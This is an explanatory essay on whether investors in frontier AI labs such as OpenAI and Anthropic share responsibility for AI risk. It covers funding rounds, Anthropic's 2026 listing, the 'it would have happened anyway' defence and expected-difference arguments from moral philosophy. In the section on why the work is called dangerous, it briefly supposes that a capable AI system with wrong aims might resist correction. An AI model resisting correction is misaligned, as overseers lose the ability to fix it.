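# Investors in frontier AI labs and the claim that the funding would have happened anyway: the expected-difference and fair-share replies

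## How frontier AI labs raise money and what "it would have happened anyway" means

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several of them spend more than they earn, and investors cover the gap. Some people think this work could end in catastrophe and ask whether its investors are partly to blame. Investors can reply that the lab would have raised the money anyway. On this view, their decision to invest affects who owns the shares but doesn't add to the danger.

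Philosophers knew the claim that "it would have happened anyway" long before AI labs existed, from debates about voting, pollution, meat and arms sales. They have two main replies. One is that a small chance of making the difference still matters a lot when the possible harm is very large. The other is that people who fund a danger together are each responsible for a share of it, even if none of them could have prevented it alone. The choice between these positions depends partly on ethics and partly on how labs raise money.

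### What the money is for

The Next Web reported in November 2026, in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some costs, of $10.9 billion. Customers paid for a little under half of what OpenAI spent, and the rest had to come from investors or lenders. The $110 billion that OpenAI announced in its February funding round would cover about ten quarters of losses that size. Without outside money, a lab in this position would survive on its large revenues, but it would have to spend much less.

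Anthropic's accounts are harder to read this way. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports revenue of $16.2 billion for the first half of 2026, against $4.6 billion for all of 2025, and a loss of $104 billion over the first nine months of 2026. Much of that loss was a one-off charge, so it is a poor guide to how fast the company spends cash.

The money mainly buys computing power, in the form of chips and the data centres that house them. Labs need it to train a model and then continuously to run the model for customers. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which announced the February round, lists compute first among the company's needs, ahead of distribution and capital. Anthropic has committed tens of billions of dollars to deals for Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources*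 (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called compute "the deepest business dilemma", a remark Dina (2026) quoted in *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace* during the week the company went public.

Some of this money returns to the investors as sales. In November 2026, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). All seven businesses make chips or rent out computing, so they can expect part of what they paid to come back this way.

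### How a private round works

In a funding round, a company sells new shares to a group of investors for an agreed total. The company sets a target sum and looks for a lead investor, who reviews its accounts, negotiates the price and usually commits a large part of the money. Other investors then decide whether to invest on the same terms.

The price is normally given as a valuation of the whole company, either before the new money arrives ("pre-money") or after ("post-money"). OpenAI's February round raised $110 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. The post-money valuation was therefore $840 billion, and the new investors together got about 13% of the company.

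Each investor bids by stating how much it wants to invest. If the bids total more than the company will take, the round is oversubscribed, and the company decides the allocations, meaning how much each investor gets. It can favour existing backers or a partner whose chips it needs, or it can scale everyone back by the same proportion. In a hypothetical $10 billion round that attracts $60 billion of bids, a proportional cut gives each bidder a sixth of what it asked for, so a fund that bid $600 million gets $100 million of shares. Without that fund, the company would still have had $59.4 billion of bids for its $10 billion of shares. Most people who say the money would have come from somewhere else have a case like this in mind.

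Order totals overstate demand, though, partly because investors expect their orders to be scaled back. A fund that wants to invest $100 million and expects to receive one sixth of its order has good reason to ask for $600 million. In *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, Ehsan (2026) makes this point about Anthropic's share listing, where orders were not binding, and treats the final price and size of a deal as better evidence of demand.

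A round can also fall short, in which case the company may lower its price, accept less money, or keep the round open while it looks for more investors. Even a successful round may fill over time. When OpenAI announced $110 billion in funding, it had three investors (Amazon with $50 billion, and SoftBank and Nvidia with $30 billion each) and expected more to join as the round went on.

Smaller investors rarely deal with a lab directly. They put money into a venture fund or a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold a particular investment. The lab then has one shareholder on its books, though that shareholder may represent hundreds of people. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading any moment*, counts more than 400 backers of Anthropic, any of which may itself pool money from many people. The Straits Times reported that, before the listing, some holders were marketing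 their stakes through such vehicles, and some investors who had secured an allocation were offering parts of it to others for a fee.

### New shares and existing shares

An investor's money reaches the lab only if the lab itself is the seller. When an investor buys existing shares from an employee or an early backer, the money goes to the seller.

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, included both new shares and shares sold by existing holders. Anthropic reported that it sold 1,103,351,354 new shares and that existing holders sold 23,648,646. At $83 a share, about $91.6 billion went to the company and just under $2 billion to those holders, so Anthropic received roughly 98 cents of each dollar, before bank fees. Someone who bought shares on the stock exchange the following afternoon, at around $97, gave Anthropic no money.

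Buyers of existing shares may still help a lab, though less directly than if they gave it cash. A high share price lets the company raise the same amount by selling fewer new shares, and it makes shares more attractive as pay for staff. The defence "my money never went to the lab" is different from "the lab would have had the money anyway".

Buyers get little control in return for their money. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, says that a company belonging to the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally has the power to choose a majority of the board. The shares held by Anthropic's business partners carry almost no votes. An outside buyer therefore contributes almost nothing to Anthropic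 except money.

### Where the labs stood in late 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the offering closed the next day. In its last private round, in May, the company had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. The listing price was about 41% above what investors paid in that round and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*.

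Reported demand grew through the week before. On 13 November The Straits Times reported, in a Bloomberg story, that orders were about six times the shares on offer and that bankers were telling would-be buyers existing backers would get priority. Three days later Dina reported orders near seven times the shares on offer, ahead of the pace of SpaceX's listing in June. Institutions had ordered about $400 billion of shares by pricing, and Ehsan reports close to $100 billion more from individuals, for whom the company had reserved up to a fifth of the deal.

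Anthropic responded by selling 980 million shares at $83, up from the 825 million it had offered at $70 to $78. The underwriters (the banks that run such a sale) also had an option on 147 million more, which they used in full. Reported totals differ so much because they count different parts of the fundraising. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives $81.3 billion, which covers the 980 million shares. Stanciuc's $107.3 billion adds the private sale to Google, Nvidia and others, and Anthropic's own $119.5 billion adds the option as well.

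The extra shares all came from the company, and existing holders sold as many as they had planned. Anthropic would have raised about $72 billion from the public offering at the top of the original price range, including the underwriters' original, smaller option. It raised $91.6 billion. The "agreed total" in the definition of a round is therefore a simplification, because strong demand raised the total here. This bears on whether a surplus bid is idle. The market was also weak, with Stan reporting American share indexes at seven-month lows on the day trading began.

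OpenAI is still private and plans to list in 2027. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reports that it has been in early talks about another private round at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more. In the week of Anthropic's listing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that demand for AI shares far exceeds supply. Altman has an interest in saying so because he has shares to sell, but the order figures support his claim.

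The third company to raise money on this scale is SpaceX, which has owned Elon Musk's AI lab xAI since February 2026 (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival...*, November). SpaceX went public in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion and raised $75 billion, or $85.7 billion with the underwriters' extra shares. It also builds rockets and runs satellites, so we can't tell from the total how much went to AI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns Google DeepMind and funds it from the rest of its business, so DeepMind holds no funding rounds of its own.

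### Why some people call the work dangerous

The worry about funding these labs is that more money buys more computing power, which tends to bring stronger models sooner, perhaps before the methods for controlling them are ready. The labs are trying to build systems that equal or surpass people at most intellectual work. Nobody has a reliable way to make such a system pursue what its makers intend, or to check that it does, and a capable system with the wrong aims might resist correction. An obedient one could still help somebody build a biological weapon or seize power. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many researchers think the danger is small or remote, and some think a careful, well-funded lab reduces it. The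 discussion below assumes that some such risk exists and asks who is responsible for it.

### Two claims in one sentence

"It would have happened anyway" can mean either that the investor's sum is too small to matter or that someone else would have supplied it. People slide from one meaning to the other, often within a single conversation, but either claim can be true when the other is false.

A little notation helps. Suppose an investor withholds a sum *s*, and other sources make up a fraction *r* of it. Call *r* the replacement rate: it is 0 if nobody makes up any of the money and 1 if others make up all of it. The lab then ends up short by

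*s* × (1 − *r*).

The replaceability claim is that the lab would have raised the same money from others, so *r* equals 1 and the shortfall is zero however large *s* is. The smallness claim doesn't depend on *r*. It is that even if the lab were short by the whole of *s*, it would do exactly what it would have done with the money.

An investor who bought ten shares in Anthropic's public offering paid $830. Anthropic received about $117.6 billion from that offering and the private sale together, so this investor supplied around seven billionths of the total and can argue that the contribution was too small to matter, even if nobody else would have bought the shares. SoftBank can't make that argument, because its $30 billion was 27% of the funding OpenAI announced in February. A defence of its investment has to rest on the claim that other investors would have supplied almost all of that money.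 If they had supplied only 90% of it, OpenAI would still have been $3 billion short, more than a quarter of its operating loss for the third quarter.

The two claims also need different evidence. Reports of oversubscribed rounds bear on the replacement rate, but they don't show whether a lab that is $830 short, or $3 billion short, builds anything different. That requires knowing how the lab turns money into chips and models. Refuting one claim also may not refute the other. For example, proof that every dollar speeds up the work doesn't show that the lab would have had fewer dollars without that investor.

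Philosophers who write about such cases rely on a few terms, which are easier to grasp away from finance.

A contribution is *pivotal* if the outcome would have been different without it. Suppose four people are pushing a stalled car off the road, and it takes all four to move it. Each of them is pivotal, because the car would stop if any one of them left. If a fifth person is standing by, ready to replace anyone who leaves, none of the four is pivotal, even though they are all pushing as hard as before.

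A *threshold* is the total that contributions must reach to change the outcome. For example, a coach firm might run a day trip only if at least thirty people book. The thirtieth booking means the trip goes ahead, while a thirty-first only fills another seat. For a lab, the threshold might be the price of a particular computing cluster.

The *expected difference* of an act is the sum of the differences it might make, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose leaving the garden gate unlatched overnight carries a one-in-fifty chance that the dog will get out and do $500 of damage, and the dog never gets out when the gate is latched. The expected difference is $10 of damage a night, even though on most nights nothing happens.

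*Collective harm* is harm that many people's acts produce together, although no single act seems to make a difference. For example, hundreds of people cutting across a lawn can wear a strip of it down to mud, even though no single crossing does visible damage.

Each person who walks across the lawn can argue only that their contribution is small, since nobody else would make the crossing they skip. Each person pushing the car supplies a quarter of the effort, so they can argue only that someone else would have taken their place. A small investor in an oversubscribed round can make both arguments, which is probably why they so often appear in a single sentence.

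## The case that one investor's money changes nothing

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round, which the company announced in May 2021 at $124 million (Anthropic 2021). He has also warned for years that AI could kill everyone. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expects "extinction in the next few years" unless people keep AI under their control, and that labs should stop training new models (Dina 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). Because he thinks the danger is serious, he needs the argument that his money changes nothing, and he has defended it in public against people who share his fears.

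### Tallinn's defence

In a 2025 online discussion, Tallinn responded to critics who often ask why he invests in AI if he is concerned about it. He said they usually assume, wrongly, that without his money AI would not arrive, or would arrive much more slowly. Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, he wrote. In most alternative histories, he argued, venture capital firms (which pool clients' money to buy stakes in young companies) fund Anthropic from the start, as they funded several other companies whose founders had left OpenAI.

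One critic replied that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up without Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who also backed the first round. Tallinn said it "certainly" would not have had a harder time, and the founders might even have got a better price. He thought they had avoided venture firms because they didn't want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. The critic then accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway.

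Tallinn also gave a reason why substitutes are easy to find. Outside AI, he said, investors almost never worry that a startup might do more harm than good. Most venture investors believe so firmly in the value of new companies that they don't treat AI as an exception. If he is right, when a worried investor refuses, many investors who don't share the worry remain.

He conceded, though, that being able to point to investors who cared about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, although he wasn't sure. He hesitated at the time because he might seem to approve of the company. He also granted that the criticism is fair if an investor should choose as one of a class of similar investors. A world in which he had declined doesn't seem obviously better to him, though he added that a difference may still emerge.

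That last concession is weaker than the claim it supports, that "nothing would have changed", which puts the effect at zero. "Not obviously better" allows for an effect of any size, as long as Tallinn can't tell whether the effect is good or bad.

In Semafor's 2023 article *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, Jaan Tallinn, who had put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups, said he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". This plan assumes the replaceability claim, since his money can displace a less careful investor's only if that investor would otherwise have funded the company. It also assumes that the swap is worth making because a careful owner can steer the company. By the time of the interview, he thought the plan had failed. Anthropic and other labs he had funded had not signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI research.

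He also recalled that when Anthropic began, he liked the idea of a lab focused on safety but worried that one more competitor meant "proliferation". That worry counts against his investment only if his money helped create Anthropic, and in 2025 he denied that it had.

Other backers don't argue that someone else would have supplied the money. Moskovitz told The New York Times that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, invested "to promote safety, not racing" (excerpted in Matrice Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*), which implies that their money would change something for the better.

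### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who did early work on digital currency, turned down an invitation to the same round, which by his account valued Anthropic at $1 billion. He wanted to avoid adding to the risk of human extinction, but his reasons had little to do with the money. He didn't want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that he trusted Anthropic's leaders to be careful enough. The company had invited a number of people known for worrying about AI, and he suspected that it wanted their implicit endorsement. They would have invested through a special purpose vehicle whose manager held all the votes, which counted against a kinder explanation he had considered, that Anthropic wanted such people to hold it to account. Dai also didn't want a financial stake to influence his opinions.

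Someone replied that Dai could have invested and said publicly that he wasn't endorsing anything. They argued that his money was trivial next to Anthropic's other funding and so "not counterfactual", meaning that nothing would have changed without it. They added that the founders would have ended up just as rich, and that most potential investors pay no attention to whether Dai invests.

This conflates the smallness claim with the replaceability claim. The remark about other investors can also count against replaceability, because if they ignore Dai's decision, none of them will invest to replace his money. In an oversubscribed round his money is replaced anyway, because the other bids are already in. But suppose a lab wants $100 million and has bids for only $95 million, including $2 million from one worried investor. If that investor withdraws and nobody reacts, the lab gets $93 million.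 The replacement rate is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, even though other investors ignore the withdrawal in both.

Another participant defended Dai's refusal and argued that early investors were far harder to replace than investors are now, when plenty want to buy into Anthropic. In this participant's view, most of the early staff joined because people concerned with safety seemed to endorse the company, so much of its value depends on that endorsement. The participant also doubted that an investor could call Anthropic bad for the world and still expect a place in later rounds, and added that an investor would lose money by supporting regulation that hurt the company and would probably face social pressure to take its side.

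The point about staff is the strongest objection to the defence, because a venture firm could have replaced Dai's money but not his standing among researchers who feared what AI might do.

### How easily could Anthropic have replaced its early money?

A $1 million stake was one part in 124 of Anthropic's first round. The same stake would have been about one part in 117,600 of the November 2026 public offering and private sale combined. An early investor's money was therefore a much larger share of the amount raised, but we can't tell from that share whether anyone else would have supplied it.

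The historical record fits Tallinn's account only loosely. In the 20VC podcast episode *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), Midha, one of Anthropic's founding investors, said that 21 of 22 venture firms turned the company down in its early days. Midha has some interest in a story about seeing what others missed. The firms might also have invested on terms they liked better, and one rich firm that says yes can fill a round. Still, 21 refusals are hard to reconcile with having no trouble raising funds.

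Most traditional venture firms stayed away from Anthropic until May 2023, when Spark Capital led a $450 million round. By then, ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted such a product. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had led Anthropic's second round, and the company listed Tallinn among the other participants. FTX paid about $500 million for non-voting shares. Bankman-Fried came from effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the best ways of doing good, and many of its members worry about AI.

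Anthropic would probably have raised some money in 2021 without investors like Tallinn. The claim that it would have raised the same sum at the same time is stronger, and the evidence for it is mostly Tallinn's own judgement. If all the first-round backers had stayed away and other investors had made up 80% of the money, the company would have started with $99.2 million, $24.8 million short. If the substitutes had needed another year to decide, it would have gone that year without any of the money.

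### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

There is a similar argument about the $30 million that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave OpenAI in 2017. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy could not profit from the grant. It did get a board seat for a few years, which was much of the reason for the grant.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, later applied the idea of replacement to OpenAI as a whole. Without it, he thought, another company would have done similar work and probably cared less about the risks. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, other things being equal. He considered the grant neither one of Open Philanthropy's best nor one of its worst.

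In a 2023 online discussion of the grant, a critic suggested that it could have done more harm than good if it contributed even 0.001% to the race between AI companies. A defender replied that a speed-up that small would be well worth accepting to make OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. But the defender admitted that the real speed-up was probably far larger. The critic's instinct was that a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh the 5% gain in focus, though the critic was open to changing their mind.

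Nobody had measured any of these figures, but the defender's main point was that the $30 million mattered much less than the people. The defender guessed that those who joined OpenAI from effective altruism had brought powerful AI forward by between six months and three years. The defender didn't think the grant was why most of them joined, but thought it might have drawn some of them in by serving as an endorsement.

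By this stage, neither side claimed that the grant had changed nothing. A funder who pays for a board seat expects to make a difference by serving on the board, and can say without contradiction that someone else would have supplied the money. The funder then has to answer for everything else that came with the grant, including any recruits who sped up the lab's work.

### An estimate for shares that already trade

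The defence looks strongest for someone with a few shares in a giant listed company. In *Ethical AI investments?*, an online discussion that seems to date from early 2023, one person described selling shares in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. The seller didn't expect to change the course of AI but didn't want to invest in the end of humanity. Another participant then tried to work out how much such a sale would cost Microsoft.

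The participant first argued that a trade can't affect a company by more than the amount traded. If each $1,000 purchase of Microsoft shares made Microsoft more than $1,000 richer, the company could profit by buying its own shares, and it would keep buying until the gain disappeared.

Below that ceiling, a lower share price might hurt Microsoft when it sells new shares, or when it uses shares to pay staff or buy other companies. The participant set both effects to zero because Microsoft had for years bought back more shares than it issued, so a lower price would, if anything, save it money. That left borrowing costs, which the participant estimated as follows.

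1. Selling $300,000 of shares, about 1,000 at the price of the time, lowers the price by one cent for one month. The participant thought both the cent and the month were overestimates.
2. Lenders charge a company more when its shares are worth less. Suppose Microsoft borrows at 2% and would have to pay 4% if its share price fell by $200. If the rate rises evenly in between, each cent off the price adds 0.0001 of a percentage point.
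3. Microsoft owes about $60 billion. A rise of 0.0001 of a percentage point on that sum costs $60,000 for a full year of lower prices, and so $5,000 for one month.
4. Microsoft spends about $50 billion a year, of which perhaps $5 billion goes to AI. If it cuts all its spending in proportion, a tenth of the $5,000 comes out of AI, which is $500.

A $300,000 sale would thus reduce funding for Microsoft's AI work by about $500, or a sixth of a cent per dollar sold. The participant called this negligible but admitted that the margin of error was larger than the estimate.

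The last step is the easiest to attack. As another participant pointed out, a company may spend most of an extra dollar on AI even if AI is only a small part of its overall spending. But even if the whole $5,000 came out of AI spending, the effect would be under two cents per dollar sold.

The participant raised and rejected a more serious objection. Microsoft has roughly 7.4 billion shares, so a one-cent fall in the share price cuts its market value by about $74 million, and perhaps that is the true cost of the sale. The participant answered that a sale moves the price for long only if it reflects news about the company's future. Professional investors who think the shares are worth $300 will buy when the price dips below that, which pushes it back up. This is the replaceability claim again, with a clear mechanism. Experts disagree about how completely such buyers undo a sale. The effect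 is probably tiny, but nobody in the discussion showed that it is zero.

The estimate doesn't apply to a lab that is selling new shares. Each cent on the share price in Anthropic's public offering was worth about $11 million to the company, though a $300,000 order would have moved the price by far less than a cent. More importantly, the Microsoft figures don't apply to an investor like Tallinn, whose money went directly to the lab.

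### Glover's paper and Williams's chemist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) treated "if I don't do it, someone else will" as one of several arguments that a single act is insignificant, alongside the claim that what I do will make too little difference to matter. He observed that most of us won't take the replacement argument very seriously once we think of particular cases. But he thought it was very hard to dispute for anyone who believes that we should decide mainly by comparing consequences.

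Glover was more critical of the claim that a contribution is too small to matter. His principle of divisibility, listed among the key points in Pomona College's lecture notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), counts each imperceptible contribution to a harm as a fraction of that harm. This answers an investor who says that $830 is too little to notice, but not one who says that the contribution makes no difference at all because someone else would replace the money. Glover didn't think that an appeal to fairness would answer the second investor either. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) recounts his argument that someone who stops pushing a car makes the others push harder, while someone who doesn't vote burdens nobody.

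The 2021 notes also report a worry that if such arguments became popular, people would use bad versions of them to excuse terrible behaviour, so perhaps only a few people should know of the good ones. Investors in AI labs give some ground for this worry, because each judges whether others would have paid and stands to gain from the answer.

Two years before Glover's paper, Bernard Williams put the same argument into a story in *Against Utilitarianism*. George has just finished his doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the job and the laboratory will still exist if George refuses.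 The job will then go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they lead to, would tell George to take the job. Williams draws that conclusion in a passage that Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’ “Against Utilitarianism”* quotes, and he counts it against utilitarianism. He thought that people are specially responsible for what they themselves do, and that we can't make sense of George's refusal by looking only at outcomes.

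George's zealous rival corresponds to Tallinn's "money that doesn't care". In both cases the defence becomes "I will do less harm than my replacement", which is a stronger claim than "I will do no harm". But Williams stipulates that somebody else will take the job, whereas an investor has to estimate whether somebody else would provide the money. A laboratory with one vacancy hires one chemist, but an AI lab that attracts more money than it asked for may decide to take more, as Anthropic did in November 2026. George could also slow the research by working without enthusiasm. An investor's dollars buy the same chips whoever sends them, so an investor can restrain the lab only by having some influence over it, and the people in Dai's position would have had no votes.

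### The defence as an argument

Written out in full, the defence has two factual premises and one moral premise.

1. If this investor declines, other investors will give the lab the same sum, on the same terms and at the same time. This is a claim of fact about markets.
2. The investor affects the lab only through the money, and doesn't also attract staff, reassure other investors or make the lab look safer than it is. This is a claim of fact too, but about reputation and influence more than about markets.
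3. So the lab will do the same work, and the world will face the same danger, whether or not this investor takes part. This follows from 1 and 2.
4. A danger counts against an act only if the danger would have been smaller without that act. This is a moral claim.
5. So the danger doesn't count against investing. This moral conclusion follows from 3 and 4.

A small investor can replace premise 1 with the claim that the sum is too small to alter what the lab builds. This is also a factual claim, but about how labs spend money. Tallinn's plan to displace careless investors needs a further premise, that he would use his position better than his replacement. That premise combines a prediction with a judgement about what counts as better. With it, the argument gives a reason to invest rather than just permission.

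The factual premises are most believable for an unknown fund that bid in Anthropic's public offering. Orders came to several times the shares on offer, and nobody joined the company because that fund had bought in. The premises are least believable for well-known critics of AI who invested in 2021, a group that includes the people who have argued most carefully about the defence.

Premise 4 is different because no figures about orders or share prices could settle it. George might agree that the laboratory will do the same research without him and still think the research counts against joining. The premise also gives real investors incomplete guidance, because they never know for certain that premise 1 is true. Someone who is 99% sure that others would supply the money still has to decide how to weigh the 1% chance that they wouldn't, and premise 4 does not cover that.

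## The expected-difference reply

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would account for the investor's remaining 1% of doubt by calculating the investment's expected difference. By this measure, even an investment that will almost certainly change nothing can count as very harmful if the unlikely result is bad enough.

Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan made the best-known version of the argument, which is about people who buy chicken and uses numbers small enough to check by hand.

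### Chickens by the crate

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. The butcher doesn't notice single sales. He orders a new crate each time he has sold another 25 birds, and the farm then raises and kills 25 more. Kagan assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than a customer enjoys eating it. A customer who buys one bird probably has no effect, because 24 purchases in 25 trigger no order. But the customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, and

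1/25 × 25 = 1.

If the butcher orders a crate of *T* birds after every *T* sales, the customer has a 1 in *T* chance of making *T* birds suffer. The expected difference is therefore one chicken's worth of suffering, whatever the size of the crate, just as if the butcher ordered one bird after every sale. Kagan assumes only that a butcher who wants neither empty shelves nor rotting stock will order about as many birds as he sells.

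Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, quotes the earlier versions of the reply before criticising them. Norcross (2004) supposes that 250 million Americans eat 25 chickens a year each, and that the industry raises 250,000 fewer birds a year each time 10,000 of these people give up chicken. One person who gives up chicken then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year, so the expected number spared is 25, the number that person used to eat. Singer (1980) holds that a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 birds is as good as the certainty of saving ten. Neither Norcross nor Singer claimed to know the real thresholds.

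Kagan then corrects his own simple picture. Suppose 67 people buy chickens one day. The butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered two if any one of them had stayed at home. That includes the fiftieth customer, whose purchase triggered the second order, because the next customer would have triggered it instead. If the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, every customer could have prevented a crate by staying away, and otherwise none of them could. A customer who has no idea what the total will be has a 1 in 25 chance of being pivotal, so the expected difference is still one bird.

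The calculation changes if the customer knows how many other people will buy chickens. Kagan imagines a customer who has proof that exactly 66 others will do so that day, and so knows that a sixty-seventh purchase will trigger nothing. He accepts that a consequentialist has no objection to that purchase unless it encourages other people to eat chicken. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defends the same concession in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020). He writes that if everyone else is certain to bring about a harm whatever one person does, that person has no reason to make a futile gesture, and the fault lies with the others.

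The investor's defence therefore holds against the expected-difference reply if the investor knows that the money changes nothing. The reply applies to investors who are only fairly sure of this.

### Adding up the steps

Budolfson also quotes a more general argument that Allan Gibbard had made in 1971. Gibbard's example is people who cheat on their use of a shared gas supply. The total effect of the cheating is the effect of one person cheating when nobody else does, plus what a second person adds when one already cheats, and so on up to the last. If the total is a calamity, at least one of these added effects must be harmful.

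Let *H*(*k*) be the harm when *k* people act, with *H*(0) = 0. The *k*-th person to act adds *H*(*k*) − *H*(*k* − 1). For *n* people, these differences add up to *H*(*n*), the whole harm, because the terms in between cancel. So if the whole harm isn't zero, at least one of the differences isn't zero.

This tells us that some step does harm, but not how much harm a particular person should expect to do. For that, the person needs a probability for standing at each step. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that exactly *k* − 1 other people act, so that this person would be the *k*-th. The expected difference is then

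*p*₁[*H*(1) − *H*(0)] + *p*₂[*H*(2) − *H*(1)] + … + *p*ₙ[*H*(*n*) − *H*(*n* − 1)].

If every step is equally likely, each has probability 1/*n*. The middle terms cancel again, so the expected difference is the average effect, *H*(*n*)/*n*, which is the whole harm divided by the number of people.

If the steps aren't equally likely, the expected difference can be far from the average effect. Suppose four farmers share a well that runs dry only if all four draw from it, and a dry well costs the village $100. The average effect is $25. A farmer who thinks it equally likely that none, one, two or three of the others will draw also gets an expected difference of $25. But a farmer who knows that one neighbour is away gets zero, and one who is 90% sure that the other three will draw gets $90. Gibbard's sum is arithmetic, so it holds for all three farmers, but the expected difference equals the average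 effect only for the first, whose uncertainty is spread evenly over the steps. Budolfson argues that people often know enough to tell that they are far from any threshold.

The calculation also includes benefits. Kagan writes *B* for the total harm that a group's acts do and *g* for the total good. One person's expected contribution is then *B*/*n* of harm and *g*/*n* of good, so the act is expected to do more harm than good only if *B* is greater than *g*. Each part of an enterprise is therefore judged the same way as the whole. An investor who believes that a lab will save more lives than it endangers can use the same arithmetic to justify investing.

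### A round of a thousand tickets

For an AI lab, the calculation needs some invented figures. They illustrate the argument and do not estimate the danger of any real company.

Suppose a lab raises $10 billion by selling 1,000 stakes of $10 million each, and nobody replaces an investor who drops out. Every $1 billion buys a block of computing power, and every block adds one in a million to the chance of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people.

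1. One block carries 8,000 expected deaths, which is 8 billion divided by a million.
2. The round pays for ten blocks, so it carries 80,000 expected deaths.
3. A block costs as much as 100 tickets. An investor who doesn't know how close the lab is to affording another block has a 1 in 100 chance of holding the ticket that decides it.
4. The expected difference of one ticket is 8,000 ÷ 100 = 80 deaths.

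The average effect gives the same answer, since 80,000 divided by 1,000 is also 80.

The investor can be almost certain that the ticket will kill nobody. It has a one in a hundred chance of buying an extra block, and an extra block has a one in a million chance of leading to a catastrophe, so the combined chance is one in a hundred million. But the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, so the expected number of deaths is still 80.

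Step 3 depends on the lab's whole budget, including money from outside the round. If the lab had no other money and spent the whole $10 billion on computing, it could afford exactly ten blocks. Any investor who withdrew would leave it with $9.99 billion and nine blocks, so every ticket would be pivotal and carry 8,000 expected deaths. If the lab had another $500 million to spend on computing, it could lose any one ticket and still buy ten blocks, so no ticket would carry any expected deaths. The 1 in 100 chance applies to an investor who can't see the whole budget and treats each position between one block and the next as equally likely.

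If every ticket is pivotal, the investors' separate figures add up to 8 million expected deaths, a hundred times the danger of the whole round. The sum is correct, because each figure measures what would change if one investor alone withdrew, and a thousand investors can truthfully give the same figure for the same block. So the 80 deaths in the main example aren't a share of the 80,000, even though the division makes them look like one. Kagan rejects the idea that a consequentialist may hold each member of a group responsible for an equal part of the harm, because that part doesn't measure what the member's own act changed.

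The example gives one expected death for each $125,000 invested. If smaller investors face the same kind of uncertainty, the same rate applies to them. Someone who spends $830, the price of ten shares in Anthropic's public offering, would make an expected difference of about 0.0066 deaths, or one death for every 150 such buyers. If there were only a 1% chance that nobody would replace the money, the expected difference would be a hundredth as large for both the $10 million investment and the $830 purchase.

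### Where a lab's thresholds might lie

A real lab doesn't buy danger in billion-dollar blocks, but some of its decisions could have a similar shape. The cases below are hypothetical.

Investors might agree that a round will go ahead only if it reaches a certain sum, called a minimum close. Suppose the minimum in the example is $6 billion. The six-hundredth ticket would then secure the money for six blocks at once, adding 48,000 expected deaths. Above the minimum, the lab would lose one block at a time if bids fell short. A minimum close could matter a great deal to a new company with few backers, but it would hardly matter in an offering as oversubscribed as Anthropic's.

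A chip order is closer to the butcher's crate, since a lab might want a whole cluster or nothing if a training run needs thousands of chips working together. Whether the lab can afford the cluster depends on its revenue, debts and other spending as well as on the funding round. An investor who knows that the round is full may still not know how close the lab is to affording its next cluster.

A data-centre contract could add another kind of threshold. The site's owner might refuse to sign a ten-year lease until the lab can show that it has a certain amount of cash. The money would then have some of its effect before the lab spent it, because the lab could use it to persuade somebody else to build.

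A supply chain can also have several thresholds. Kagan points out that the butcher really calls a supplier, who calls the farm only after enough butchers have called. A lab's order may likewise be one of many that a chipmaker needs before it pays for more factory capacity. With each added link, one investor is less likely to make a difference, but any difference made is larger.

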